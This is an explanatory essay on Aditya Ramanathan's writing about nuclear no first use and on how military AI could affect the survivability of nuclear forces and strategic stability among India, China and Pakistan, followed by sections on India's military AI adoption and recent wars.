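# Aditya Ramanathan on military AI and strategic stability from an Indian perspective

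## Aditya Ramanathan's work and India's security setting

Aditya Ramanathan is an Indian researcher at the Takshashila Institution, a public-policy think tank in Bengaluru. He writes about nuclear weapons policy, outer space and the technology of India's armed forces. India has disputed borders with two other nuclear-armed states, China and Pakistan. Military AI here means software that performs military tasks such as recognising targets, analysing intelligence, planning, or steering armed or unarmed vehicles. It could change how safe each of the three states believes its nuclear weapons are, and so affect strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons.

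Ramanathan trained as a journalist. According to a short biography from the Takshashila Institution, he worked at the business newspaper Mint and as a freelancer, and has also written on colonial-era Indian military history. The institution's profile *Aditya Ramanathan* lists him as head of its Advanced Military Technologies Programme and of its work on outer space. He helped set up its main podcast, All Things Policy, and co-hosted Yuddha, a podcast on Indian military history. The profile gives his rank as "Associate Fellow" in the heading but "Research Fellow" in the text. The most recent source, the staff list *Team Takshashila*, listed him as an Associate Fellow in June 2026.

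Takshashila is an independent public policy centre that publishes research and runs courses. Nitin Pai, its director, founded it with Narayan Ramachandran. It says on the page of its *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme*, whose team includes Ramanathan, that it studies technology "from an Indian national interest perspective". That perspective affects the conclusions. When Adya Madhavan, a colleague of Ramanathan's, discussed autonomous weapons on All Things Policy, she wanted India to champion human accountability in combat without restricting its own research and development, a condition that a campaigner for a ban would be unlikely to add.

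Takshashila does not require its staff to take the same position, though. It describes the posts on its *Blogs* page as individual views, separate from its policy recommendations. A colleague's opinion is therefore weak evidence of what Ramanathan thinks, even if both work on the same subject.

### Publications since 2019

Takshashila's *Research* page lists fifteen works for Ramanathan, dated from June 2019 to December 2024. Twelve carry his name, of which he wrote four alone and eight with others.

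Ramanathan's work on nuclear policy came first. In *Nuclear First Use*, Ramanathan, Mehta and Kini (2019) examined why states keep the option of using nuclear weapons first. They found that six of the eight nuclear-weapons states they counted had not ruled it out (the usual count today is nine). In November 2021, he and Aditya Pareek published a research note on the United States and no first use.

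His largest project on the subject is *The Sheathed Sword*, an anthology on nuclear no first use that he edited with Lt Gen Prakash Menon (retired), who directs Takshashila's Strategic Studies Programme. Bloomsbury published it in September 2022, and Takshashila described it then as the first edited volume on no first use in nearly four decades. The contributors include the strategists Colin Gray, Bruno Tertrais and Rajesh Basrur, and they disagree about whether a worldwide no-first-use agreement is feasible or even desirable. According to Takshashila's summary of the book, the present danger is less a deliberate nuclear attack than some mixture of misjudgment, miscommunication and accident.

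Most of his later work is about space. He wrote a research note on space stations with Pareek in February 2022. He was the sole author of a discussion document on human spaceflight in November 2023 and a paper on the governance of the Moon in January 2024. Four of the six newspaper columns under his name on Takshashila's *Commentary* page are also about space, including pieces on the Chandrayaan-3 lunar landing and the four test pilots India chose for its first crewed missions.

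His other research is more scattered. It includes a 2020 assessment of the Saudi–Russian oil price war and a 2021 book chapter on India in the Arctic. He wrote a 2022 article on bioweapons with Shambhavi Naik, now Takshashila's head of research, and a December 2023 working paper on the Israel–Hamas war with three colleagues. He also signed two joint submissions to a parliamentary committee on the science budget, and reviewed a book.

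The two remaining columns come closest to military AI. In *Drones are changing warfare. India needs to move fast*, for Moneycontrol, Ramanathan recommended joint ventures over self-reliance, and a culture of collaboration between the military and industry. Self-reliance is the Indian government's declared aim in defence production, so he was disagreeing with official policy. His other Moneycontrol column criticised the army's piecemeal buying of rifles and called for data-based procurement. Both columns are about how India acquires weapons, and neither discusses what software should be allowed to decide.

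### Who wrote what on military AI

Ramanathan has not written or co-written any research paper or signed column in Takshashila's lists that is mainly about AI. His clearest link to one is an acknowledgement in *A Survey of Military AI Technologies*, where Madhavan and Sahu (2024) thank him for "valuable contributions and feedback". An older version of his Takshashila profile lists their paper under the heading "Aditya's Work", so a reader could easily mistake it for his.

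Military AI falls within Ramanathan's responsibilities as head of Takshashila's *Advanced Military Technologies* programme. Takshashila says the programme covers space power, nuclear weapons, and how remotely piloted vehicles, AI and advanced computing will shape India's armed forces. The programme also follows India's part in international negotiations on these technologies. Ramanathan sets the programme's agenda, but colleagues have done most of its writing on military AI. Madhavan (2025) is the sole author of the institution's paper on autonomous weapons, *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS*. Yusuf Unjhawala wrote an earlier newspaper column on AI and intelligence sharing.

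Takshashila's *Our Research* lists about 350 press articles up to July 2026. They include columns on military AI by Madhavan, in The Hindu in February 2026 and Moneycontrol in June, and by Arindam Goswami, in Moneycontrol in May. Ramanathan's name does not appear in the list. This is some evidence that he wrote no columns on military AI in 2025 and 2026, when the list has many entries. It is almost no evidence about earlier years, because the list also omits space columns that he certainly published in 2023 and 2024.

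The podcasts add little. Madhavan was a guest on an episode about autonomous weapons, which he discussed with Shobhankita Reddy. Ramanathan joined a different episode, about technology agreements between India and the United States. Kotasthane advertised it in *Technopolitik*, the institution's technology newsletter, as a discussion of semiconductors, telecommunications, and other fields.

The views in papers Ramanathan wrote alone should be credited to him, those in joint papers to everyone who signed them, and Madhavan's arguments to her, whatever advice he gave her.

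The survey by Madhavan and Sahu is still the best source on what the institution's researchers mean by military AI. AI is a set of technologies that spreads into other machines, and they prefer to think of it as a general-purpose technology like steam power, an example they take from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. They think the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. If they are right, AI will affect the nuclear balance mainly through equipment that states already own, such as satellites, patrol aircraft, drones and communications networks, and analysts will learn very little from counting "AI weapons" as they count warheads.

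Madhavan and Sahu sort the software by what it does. Analytical systems look for patterns in satellite images or drone feeds. Predictive systems forecast things like which engine will fail or where an ambush is likely. Operational systems carry out tasks themselves, such as steering a drone or defending a network against intruders.

They also sort it by the role people play. With a human "in the loop", the software recommends and a person makes the final decision. With a human "on the loop", the software acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", the software acts alone on criteria people set beforehand. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) can select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, although states dispute the exact definition.

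The arrangements these labels describe may not work in practice. A supervisor with two seconds to overrule a machine is formally on the loop but can do almost nothing. The kind of human control that matters for responsibility requires a person who can understand, authorise and stop a use of force. Madhavan and Sahu note that systems which learn their own rules from data become harder to explain as they grow more complex, and can behave in ways nobody anticipated. They limited their survey to "narrow" systems, each built for a specific task. That was a reasonable choice in December 2024, but it fits the general-purpose models of 2026 less well.

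### Stability, survival and no first use

A hypothetical case shows why nuclear strategists care so much about whether weapons would survive an attack. Country A has 50 nuclear missiles in silos, and country B knows where every silo is. B calculates that a surprise attack would destroy 45 of them and that its missile defences could stop most of the remaining five. In a bad enough crisis, B has a reason to attack first. A can make the same calculation, so it has a reason to launch before B does, and a war could start even if neither government wants one.

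If A moves 20 of its missiles to submarines that B cannot find, the same attack, with the same success rate, destroys 27 of the 30 missiles left in silos. A still has 23, enough to ruin B's largest cities. B gains nothing worthwhile by striking first, and A has time to check its information and perhaps discover that the warning was false.

Those 23 missiles are A's second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Strategists call B's attack on the silos counterforce, meaning an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. A no-first-use (NFU) pledge is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack. The pledge depends on the submarines, or on something else that preserves the ability to retaliate, because a government that expects to lose its whole arsenal in the first hour is under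 great pressure to break it.

AI becomes relevant to the example if B acquires software that can find the submarines in a mass of sonar and satellite data. A's position then moves back toward the first case, even though neither side has built another missile. This may happen even if the software works badly, as long as A believes it works. An article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes this pressure from better detection along with two others: conventional weapons accurate enough to hit hardened nuclear sites, and a shrinking time between locating a target and striking it. Each of the three leaves the defender with less time or fewer weapons.

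### India between China and Pakistan

The two-country example is too simple for India, which has to deter two neighbours at once. India fought a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. India has also fought Pakistan repeatedly since both countries became independent in 1947.

India's elite did not initially want nuclear weapons. Basrur, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Modernization*, traces this early attitude to the experience of the national movement and the Cold War, and to Gandhi's moral rejection of the new weapon. India nevertheless carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear test in 1974 and openly tested weapons in May 1998. Pakistan tested its own within weeks.

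Of India's two nuclear-armed neighbours, China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan has made no such pledge. Pakistan faces a larger Indian army and keeps open the option of using nuclear weapons to stop a conventional defeat. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a short-range missile for use against advancing troops. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 China had about 600 warheads, India about 180 and Pakistan about 170.

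Takshashila's military technology programme lists work on the "nuclear trilemma" among India, China and Pakistan. For example, if India builds better satellites and software to track Chinese missile units in Tibet, Pakistani planners have to ask whether India could now find their mobile launchers too, because the same satellites pass over Pakistan. If Pakistan responds by dispersing its weapons or adding to them, India's attempt to become safer on its border with China will have made it less secure on its border with Pakistan. This can happen even if India does not intend to threaten Pakistan, because Pakistan has to plan for what the equipment can do.

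Researchers at ISAS, the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, accordingly treat China and Pakistan together when they discuss how emerging technologies are reshaping deterrence for India. They point to Indian investment in drones, counter-drone systems and satellite surveillance, which let India watch contested borders and carry out precise attacks. Although these capabilities are conventional, a neighbour has to consider them when judging whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack.

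### The 2003 doctrine

The Cabinet Committee on Security, a group of senior ministers who meet under the prime minister, set out India's official response to this setting in a short statement on 4 January 2003. In it, India commits to a "credible minimum deterrent", a force large enough to make retaliation believable but not intended to match a rival's warhead count. India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on Indian forces anywhere, and will not use them against states that have none.

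India's no-first-use pledge has an exception for major attacks with biological or chemical weapons, after which India keeps the option of a nuclear reply. The pledge is therefore narrower than China's, and a strict supporter of no first use can fairly object that the exception permits a nuclear first strike.

The ministers also declared that retaliation would be "massive" and would inflict unacceptable damage. The threat is easy to believe as a response to an attack on an Indian city, but harder to believe if Pakistan fires a single small weapon at Indian tanks, possibly on Pakistani soil. India would then be answering a battlefield strike by destroying cities, and could expect the same in return. The Nasr missile challenges the threat's credibility in this second case.

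Under India's nuclear doctrine, only the civilian political leadership can order a nuclear strike, through the Nuclear Command Authority. The prime minister chairs its Political Council, which alone can authorise use. The national security adviser chairs its Executive Council, which advises and carries out orders. The ministers also approved alternative chains of command in case an attack kills or cuts off the leadership, because surviving weapons would not deter an attacker if nobody had the authority to order their use. These people and procedures, with the sensors and communications that connect them, make up India's nuclear command and control.

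The ministers' 2003 rule on authority does not mention AI but is still directly relevant to it. In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026) compares a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems with a statement India made to the Conference on Disarmament in 2026. He finds that both reflect the conviction that human judgment must remain central to nuclear decisions.

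That leaves open what software may do earlier, when it sorts warning signals or tracks an opponent's launchers, which shapes what the prime minister believes is happening. SIPRI (2026) surveyed AI in the nuclear postures of China, India and the United States and found no official clarity on posture or norms. Its researchers had to rely on technical, media and industry reports to identify where the three governments might be keeping a human in control.

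## No first use, nuclear survival and AI

Ramanathan argues that threats to use nuclear weapons first are hard to believe and make crises more dangerous. He has made this case alone, with Mehta and Kini, and with Pareek. The argument depends on a country still having enough weapons to retaliate after being attacked first, and AI could make that less certain.

### Ramanathan's case against first use

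Ramanathan and colleagues examined six reasons a state might use nuclear weapons first. It might want to disarm an opponent, stop a conventional invasion, force another state to give something up, protect an ally, destroy a rival's nuclear programme or conquer territory. In most of these cases, an opponent that can retaliate will doubt that anyone would start a war that ruins both sides, and a nuclear attack on an opponent that cannot retaliate is usually out of all proportion to the dispute.

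Some states plan to fire a few small nuclear weapons at advancing troops and hold the rest in reserve to prevent a bigger war. Ramanathan and his co-authors object that this plan relies on deterrence after deterrence has already failed to prevent war. An enemy that has just suffered horrific casualties may care more about revenge than about stopping.

Their discussion of disarming strikes matters most for AI. They thought a rational leader was very unlikely to attempt one, because even a handful of surviving missiles could devastate the attacker. Soot from burning cities might also ruin harvests far beyond the target. They cited an opposing view from the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued in 2017 that better accuracy and sensing had made such strikes more feasible.

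Ramanathan applied the argument to Pakistan in September 2019, a month after India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, suggested that the future of the no-first-use (NFU) pledge would depend on circumstances. In *The Case Against Weakening India’s No First Use Policy*, an article for the news site The Wire, he called the idea that India could destroy Pakistan's arsenal in a first strike "pure fantasy". He expected it to become even more far-fetched as Pakistan moved weapons to sea. He argued that threatening such a strike would give India no usable military option and would bring nuclear risks into a crisis early. He wanted to keep those risks low partly so that India would have room to fight a limited conventional war before outside powers pressed it to stop.

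He also doubted that Pakistan would use its short-range Nasr rocket early in a war. The rocket's crew would have to drive close to the front, get accurate, real-time information on moving Indian forces, and fire before Indian aircraft or artillery found them. This part of the argument may now be weaker, because cheap drones and image-recognition software could supply some of that information, but the same tools would also help India find the rocket. His larger point, that Pakistan could not control India's response, does not depend on technology.

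In *The US & No First Use*, Ramanathan and Pareek (2021) accepted that a no-first-use pledge, with few exceptions, assumes that a state's weapons and command structure can survive a first strike. In return, the state can do without the elaborate surveillance and highly accurate missiles it would need to find and destroy an opponent's arsenal.

Ramanathan and Pareek wanted India to press the United States to join it in seeking a global no-first-use (NFU) agreement, and AI was one of their reasons. Arms control treaties usually limit particular weapons, and states must be able to check that others are complying. Ramanathan and Pareek expected those checks to become harder as states built AI into their nuclear forces. A global NFU pledge would not require anyone to give up a weapon. According to the Takshashila Institution, Ramanathan repeated the point when he and Menon launched *The Sheathed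 Sword* in November 2022, saying that such a pledge does not seek to regulate the structure of nuclear forces. He has no signed chapter in the book.

This makes the pledge easier to sign but limits the protection it offers. A government could join a global agreement and keep improving the software it uses to track its neighbour's launchers. The neighbour would then grow more worried about that government's capabilities, despite its promise about intentions.

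Ramanathan's only other passage on AI in these papers is in the 2019 critique. He, Mehta and Kini wrote that AI could be used in every part of a nuclear force, from surveillance and missile guidance to early warning and command, but was prone to "crippling failures" with unpredictable consequences. They thought first-use policies would worsen the resulting fears about survival. Both passages are short and co-written, and neither explains how software would find a hidden missile.

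His concern with survival is clearer in a 2024 comment to The New Indian Express, which Takshashila reproduced in *Aditya Ramanathan quoted in the TNIE on India’s military buildup*. He said that most studies put India's arsenal at 150 to 200 warheads and that any increase was a direct response to China. He argued that India had to ensure that enough of its forces could survive a Chinese first strike and inflict unacceptable damage, and called its response "cautious and well-reasoned". Basrur likewise finds that India has not seriously tried to catch up with China's much larger arsenal. A modest increase to help India's forces survive is consistent with NFU.

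### How AI could expose a nuclear force

India protects its land-based missiles mainly by moving them. The Arms Control Association's *Twenty-Five Years of Overt Nuclear India* (2023) reports that all of them travel by road or rail, and that a nuclear-powered submarine with short-range missiles makes periodic patrols. India commissioned a second such submarine in August 2024.

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it, recognise it among thousands of other vehicles, pass its position to a missile unit and hit it before it drives away. AI could speed up the first two steps. The American political scientist Horowitz (2026) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* how drones could watch an area continuously while algorithms combine their images with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, an attacker could place sensors in the narrow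 passages that submarines use and train software to detect their traces. A US Navy research programme called Task Force Ocean collected ocean data to try to build software that tracks better than people do.

Faster conventional fighting could also reduce the time leaders have to decide. A government that expects to lose its command centres within hours may prepare to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or authorise local commanders in advance to fire. Either policy could exist alongside a formal NFU pledge, but a government that launched on a false warning would break that pledge while believing it was retaliating.

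False warnings have happened often enough to make this a practical worry. Ramanathan, Mehta and Kini recount that in 1979 American computers showed an attack by 2,200 Soviet missiles because someone had loaded a training tape. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a malfunction. Software that learns from data has a particular weakness here because there is no large record of real attacks, so engineers would have to train it on simulated ones.

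A person checking the software may not catch its mistakes. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. The aided participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Ramanathan and his co-authors accept that false alarms can occur between two states with NFU pledges, but expect them to be rarer and less frightening than between states that might strike first.

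A conventional attack could also look like the start of a nuclear one. According to ThePrint, China's rocket force has 2,200 conventional missiles, which share command and targeting facilities with its nuclear ones. Ramanathan and Pareek had already singled out the DF-26, a Chinese missile that can switch quickly between conventional and nuclear warheads. If India used AI to find and destroy DF-26 launchers in a border war, Chinese commanders might conclude that India was dismantling their nuclear force. Cyber attacks carry a similar risk because, as the Lowy Institute's *India's military tech leap risks nuclear chasm* points out, an attack on conventional targets can disable command systems that nuclear forces also use.

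### An illustration with 50 launchers

The numbers below are invented. A defender has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 50 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*⁵⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 50 | Chance that none survives | Launchers needed for 15 to survive on average |
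|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15 | practically zero | 50 |
| 0.90 | 5 | about 0.5% | 150 |
| 0.98 | 1 | about 36% | 750 |

When *p* is 0.90, Ramanathan's argument about surviving missiles holds comfortably, since the attacker has only about one chance in 200 of escaping retaliation. Raising *p* to 0.98 cuts the average number of survivors from five to one and makes total success a realistic possibility, though the attacker still has a 64% chance of facing at least one surviving launcher. To be 95% sure of destroying all 50, it would need a *p* of about 0.999. At 0.98, a leader choosing between peace and war should still be deterred, but one who believes that nuclear war is about to begin anyway might prefer facing one missile to facing 50.

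The last column shows how better tracking could start an arms race. A defender that responded only by adding launchers would need three times as many at 0.90, and fifteen times as many at 0.98, to keep the same retaliatory force. That would remove much of the saving that Ramanathan and Pareek expected from NFU.

AI would raise *p* mostly by helping the attacker locate the launchers. Suppose a missile destroys its target 95% of the time when the location is right. Then *p* is 0.70 if the attacker has the right location about 74% of the time, and 0.90 if the location is right about 95% of the time. Even if the location were always right, *p* would be only 0.95, so reaching 0.98 would require a better missile or a second shot at each launcher.

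The calculation leaves out submarines, missile defences, the defender's efforts to hide and the chance that an order to fire never arrives. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because a cloudy day or a jammed satellite link could save many launchers at once, while a broken code could expose them all. The attacker also would not know *p*, because it could test its software in exercises but never against an opponent trying to hide in a real war.

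### Horowitz on confidence and risk

Horowitz doubts that AI will expose nuclear forces as easily as its surveillance capabilities suggest. Locating a launcher is of little use if it moves before a missile arrives, and an attacker attempting a disarming strike would have to track and hit many launchers at once across a large country. Small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, so following a submarine continuously is hard. Monitoring even the known passages would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve along with AI. He adds that software that recognises a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think.

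His main claim is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less reason it has to hand risky jobs to AI. A state that fears losing its weapons may accept an unreliable system because it is fast. Horowitz names North Korea "or even Pakistan" as countries that might be tempted to automate. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a technology more than they should. Later they may trust it too little, until experience teaches them what it can do.

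This gives India a reason to care how safe Pakistan's weapons are from attack. If Indian surveillance made Pakistan doubt that its launchers would survive, Pakistan might automate its warning systems, and errors in those systems would endanger India. This reasoning supports Ramanathan's opposition to threats of disarming strikes.

Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in the survival of its nuclear forces shapes how it uses AI, but AI surveillance can also reduce that confidence, so the effect could reinforce itself. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to settle the matter. His argument works better as a prediction about which states will take risks than as reassurance that second-strike forces will stay secure.

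### What India and China have disclosed

In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Saalman (2026) found that official Indian documents on military AI almost never discuss nuclear weapons. A 2018 defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare without giving specifics. A July 2022 report by the Department of Defence Production covered autonomous weapons, surveillance and many other topics but never used the word "nuclear".

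Saalman found signs of AI in the manufacture of India's nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles, and in the systems that manage the machinery of its next warships, including nuclear vessels. She judges that India's advances in AI weaponry are not strongly nuclear-related so far, but could have nuclear uses later. Software that helps a factory build missiles more reliably has little effect on stability, whereas software used to warn the prime minister of an incoming missile could have a very large one. India has disclosed almost nothing about its use of AI in missile warning.

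China's programme appears broader. Saalman lists AI-related functions in the guidance of the DF-26 and hypersonic glide vehicles, and in radars, early-warning platforms and satellites. Her inventory shows where AI seems to be present, but not how well it would find an Indian launcher in the mountains. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe both China and the United States as opaque about AI's role in their command systems.

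Chinese analysts have the same fear about the United States that Indians have about China. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Saalman describes, says that AI could upset the nuclear balance even if it could not destroy a whole arsenal, because weakening the credibility of retaliation would be enough. It also suggests responses, including stronger silos, attacks on the enemy's sensors, and deception. If China adopts such measures against the United States, they will protect its weapons from India too.

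### Indian disagreements over restraint

Some Indian strategists think NFU was a mistake regardless of AI. Lieutenant General Balraj Nagal, a former head of the command that manages India's nuclear forces, argues that the pledge needlessly restricts India, according to Firstpost's *India's No First Use nuclear theology rooted in wars country might fight*. He wants a doctrine that is either ambiguous or openly allows first use. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser who wrote the foreword to *The Sheathed Sword*, suggested in his book *Choices* that India might find it useful to strike first if an enemy launch were imminent. The Lowy Institute's *India's nuclear doctrine should no longer be taken for granted* says that adopting this idea would end the pledge.

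Better tracking strengthens Nagal's case, because waiting to be struck first is much less tolerable if only one launcher will survive than if 15 will. But an enemy that believed India might fire early would have more reason to attack even earlier, and India would be relying on a warning that could be false.

In an article for ThePrint on 16 May 2023, Lt Gen Prakash Menon, Ramanathan's co-editor, urged India to declare that it would not use AI to launch nuclear weapons autonomously. Bharat Karnad, a scholar at the Centre for Policy Research in Delhi who had served in the group that drafted India's nuclear doctrine, responded with *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*.

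Karnad's argument is serious despite the insults. He wrote that nobody yet knew what AI could do for a nuclear force, so India would be giving up leverage before acquiring it. He also thought Menon overestimated how many countries would follow India's example, and he cited Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru's campaign against nuclear tests in the 1950s. The campaign led to the 1963 treaty, and by signing it India left itself only the more expensive option of testing underground. Karnad wants India to resume testing and build a larger and more varied arsenal, so his objection to Menon is part of a wider objection to restraint.

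Karnad treats Menon's proposal as a renunciation of AI throughout India's nuclear forces, but the declaration in Menon's title is much narrower. India could promise that a person will order every launch and still use AI to analyse radar data, plan patrols or guide missiles. It would give up only a machine that could start a nuclear war without the prime minister, and the 2003 doctrine already reserves the decision to launch to political leaders. The complaint about lost leverage is therefore weak. Karnad's doubts about India's influence are harder to dismiss, because China and Pakistan would not have to make the same promise, and India could not inspect their software if they did.

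Governments have since moved toward Menon's position. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) cites their agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament on 24 February 2026 that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons.

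India had nevertheless abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. The Assembly warned that AI in nuclear command could bring excessive trust in machines, malfunctions, cyber vulnerabilities and shorter decision times, and it called on states to publish national policies on human oversight. Ballawar attributes the abstention to a concern that the text did not fully reflect the security needs of all states, particularly those with nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He writes that India wants such norms to come from consensus and bind everyone equally, and that it worries that too much attention to AI's risks could stigmatise technology that developing countries need. This is his interpretation, not an official explanation of the vote. India has made the central promise in its own words, but it has not endorsed the resolution's request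 to publish a policy.

### Whether restraint survives better detection

A promise that humans will make launch decisions reduces the danger of an automatic launch, but it doesn't make missiles harder to find. In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed the theory that advanced AI could take away a state's ability to retaliate. AI might help an attacker find and destroy all of the state's weapons at once, disable its command networks, or improve the attacker's own missile defences. Partial progress on all three could together be enough.

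Such progress would weaken Ramanathan's claim that a disarming strike is not credible, since that claim depends on the attacker's fear of the missiles that escape. It would also strengthen his claim that first-use policies make crises more dangerous, because each government would have more reason to fear that the other was about to strike. India would then need mutual restraint with its neighbours more, but would find its own pledge harder to keep.

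The Statesman's *Deterrence Revisited* calls for a review of how well India's weapons and command system would survive an attack, along with more sea-based forces and secure communications. Spending on these measures would preserve the time that no first use requires. Putting missiles on higher alert would be quicker and cheaper, but it would use up that time and leave India more exposed to a false warning.

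The choice between Ramanathan's position and Nagal's therefore depends largely on whether nuclear weapons will remain easier to hide than to find. If submarines, decoys and frequent movement can continue to evade sensors at a price India can afford, India can still retaliate after an attack and has little reason to abandon its no-first-use pledge. If they cannot, a future prime minister may have to decide whether to wait for proof of an attack that could destroy nearly everything India would use to retaliate.

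## Recent wars, US–China rivalry and India's military use of AI

Ramanathan has written more about where India gets its military technology than about the software inside it. Two short, co-written papers on the wars in West Asia examine what India could lose if Israel, one of its main arms suppliers, became isolated or had no weapons to spare. This matters for AI because Israel supplies many of the Indian military's drones and sensors that could run AI software.

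### Two papers on war in West Asia

Ramanathan, Kotasthane, Sarthak Pradhan and Satya Sahu published *The Techno-Economic Impact of the Israel-Hamas War* (2023) two months after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. They considered four courses the war might take in 2024: Israel's partners other than the United States abandon it, Israel faces a long war with unrest at home, the fighting spreads across the region, or Israel wins quickly. They used these scenarios to compare risks, not as forecasts.

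India bought $2.9 billion of Israeli arms between 2012 and 2022, more than any other country. Most were sensors, missiles, guided munitions and uncrewed aircraft. Ramanathan and his co-authors thought India could cope with an isolated Israel, which would be eager to prove itself a reliable supplier and might offer better terms. They worried most about a regional war, in which Israel would keep its air and naval equipment for its own forces and India might have to suspend defence ties for years to avoid angering the Gulf states. Those states and Iraq supplied 57% of India's crude oil imports and 74% of its natural gas imports in 2022–23.

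Intel makes processors in Israel, and the co-authors expected Indian buyers to switch quickly to its rival AMD if war closed the plants. This understates the problem, because AMD relies mostly on factories in Taiwan, so the switch would replace India's exposure to a war with Iran with exposure to one with China. The co-authors also expected India to keep buying Israeli spyware through companies registered abroad, which would let it deny the purchases. They treated this as a question of supply and did not discuss whether India should buy spyware.

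They advised the government to track the war in real time and prepare contingency plans, with diplomats, administrators, military officers and intelligence officials working together under the National Security Council. They also wanted India to expand and better organise its petroleum reserves.

Madhavan and Ramanathan returned to the subject in *Implications for India from West Asia's War* (2024), published three days after Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel. They saw three strains on Indian policy: the diplomatic cost of friendship with Israel, possible friction between Israel and the Gulf monarchies, and worsening relations with Iran. They discussed technology mainly as a reason for India to value Israel, citing its strength in semiconductors and cybersecurity. They recommended a "cautious yet flexible" approach, in which India would keep some distance from Israel's actions,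 be ready to adjust if alignments changed, and continue calling for an early end to the fighting.

In 2023, Madhavan and Ramanathan thought war in the Persian Gulf unlikely "at the moment" because Iran had been acting with calculation. A regional war began in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *India's Response to the West Asian War*, a brief by another Takshashila researcher (Saraf 2026), covers India's efforts to protect its citizens, evacuate seafarers and secure energy supplies. The 2023 paper's worst scenario included similar dangers, but in that scenario they arose from the war in Gaza spreading. Ramanathan discussed the new war in a video interview with the news site Newslaundry. *Shadow of West Asia on the Indo-Pacific*, an issue of Takshashila's newsletter The Indian Radius, lists the workings of Iran's Shahed drone and the sinking of an Iranian ship among his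 topics.

Neither war paper discusses deepfakes or information warfare, and Ramanathan has no known published work on either subject.

### What holds military AI back in India

Takshashila's account of India's own military AI comes from a survey by Ramanathan's colleagues Madhavan and Sahu. They write that the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, unveiled 75 AI products for the armed forces in 2022, and they cite reports that the army uses more than 140 AI systems along the borders with China and Pakistan to identify and classify targets. These numbers are weak evidence of performance, and much of the survey is about why such systems fail to spread.

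Data is the first obstacle. A program that recognises tanks in drone footage has to learn from many labelled images, and if those images show only deserts, it may fail in snow. Militaries classify much of this material, so developers struggle to obtain it, and little data exists on rare events such as large cyberattacks. Remote bases may also lack the electricity and computing power to run the software quickly.

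The services make this worse by keeping their data in separate systems. If an army radar and an air force radar track the same aircraft, software that receives only the army's data loses the aircraft when it leaves the army radar's range. Software that receives both sets of data in incompatible formats may count the aircraft twice. The services need to agree on how to share their data before better algorithms can solve either problem.

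Madhavan applied this argument to India in a column for The Hindu from around the start of 2025, which Takshashila Dispatch's *AI and the Military* quotes. She called for changes to deal with "the inter-service silos and an overreliance on PSUs" (public sector undertakings, the state-owned firms that make much of India's military equipment). She considered money an even bigger problem, because AI needs expensive data centres and India is already paying to replace old aircraft. Her complaint about state firms is close to Ramanathan's call, in his column on drones, for the military and industry to work together more.

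Another colleague, Anil Raman, reached a similar conclusion from the war with Iran. *The War of Disruption* (Raman 2026) argues that a weaker country can prevail if it absorbs the first blow and keeps imposing costs until its enemy loses the political will to continue. India has to be able to do this to China, and to stop Pakistan from claiming that it fought India to a draw. He thinks India's institutions are the main constraint, ahead of its equipment.

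### The fighting of May 2025

A few months after Madhavan's column, India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on the night of 6–7 May 2025, in a campaign it called Operation Sindoor. According to The Week's *Evolution of India’s defence* (2026), the two countries used cruise and long-range missiles against each other for the first time and fought a full-scale drone war. Pakistan flew Turkish drones, while the Indian army flew Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones. Indian naval commandos used the Palm 400, an AI-enabled loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it.

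India's use of Israeli drones supports the concern in Ramanathan's first war paper about what would happen if Israel needed all its weapons at home. The evidence on divisions between the services is mixed. The Indian government's press office, PIB, presents the operation as a model of cooperation and credits reforms such as creating a Chief of Defence Staff in 2019. *Operation Sindoor and Indias Future Warfighting Readiness Lessons Learnt* (2025), from the army's think tank CLAWS, praises the three services' coordinated missile strikes but finds that they exposed "command integration fissures".

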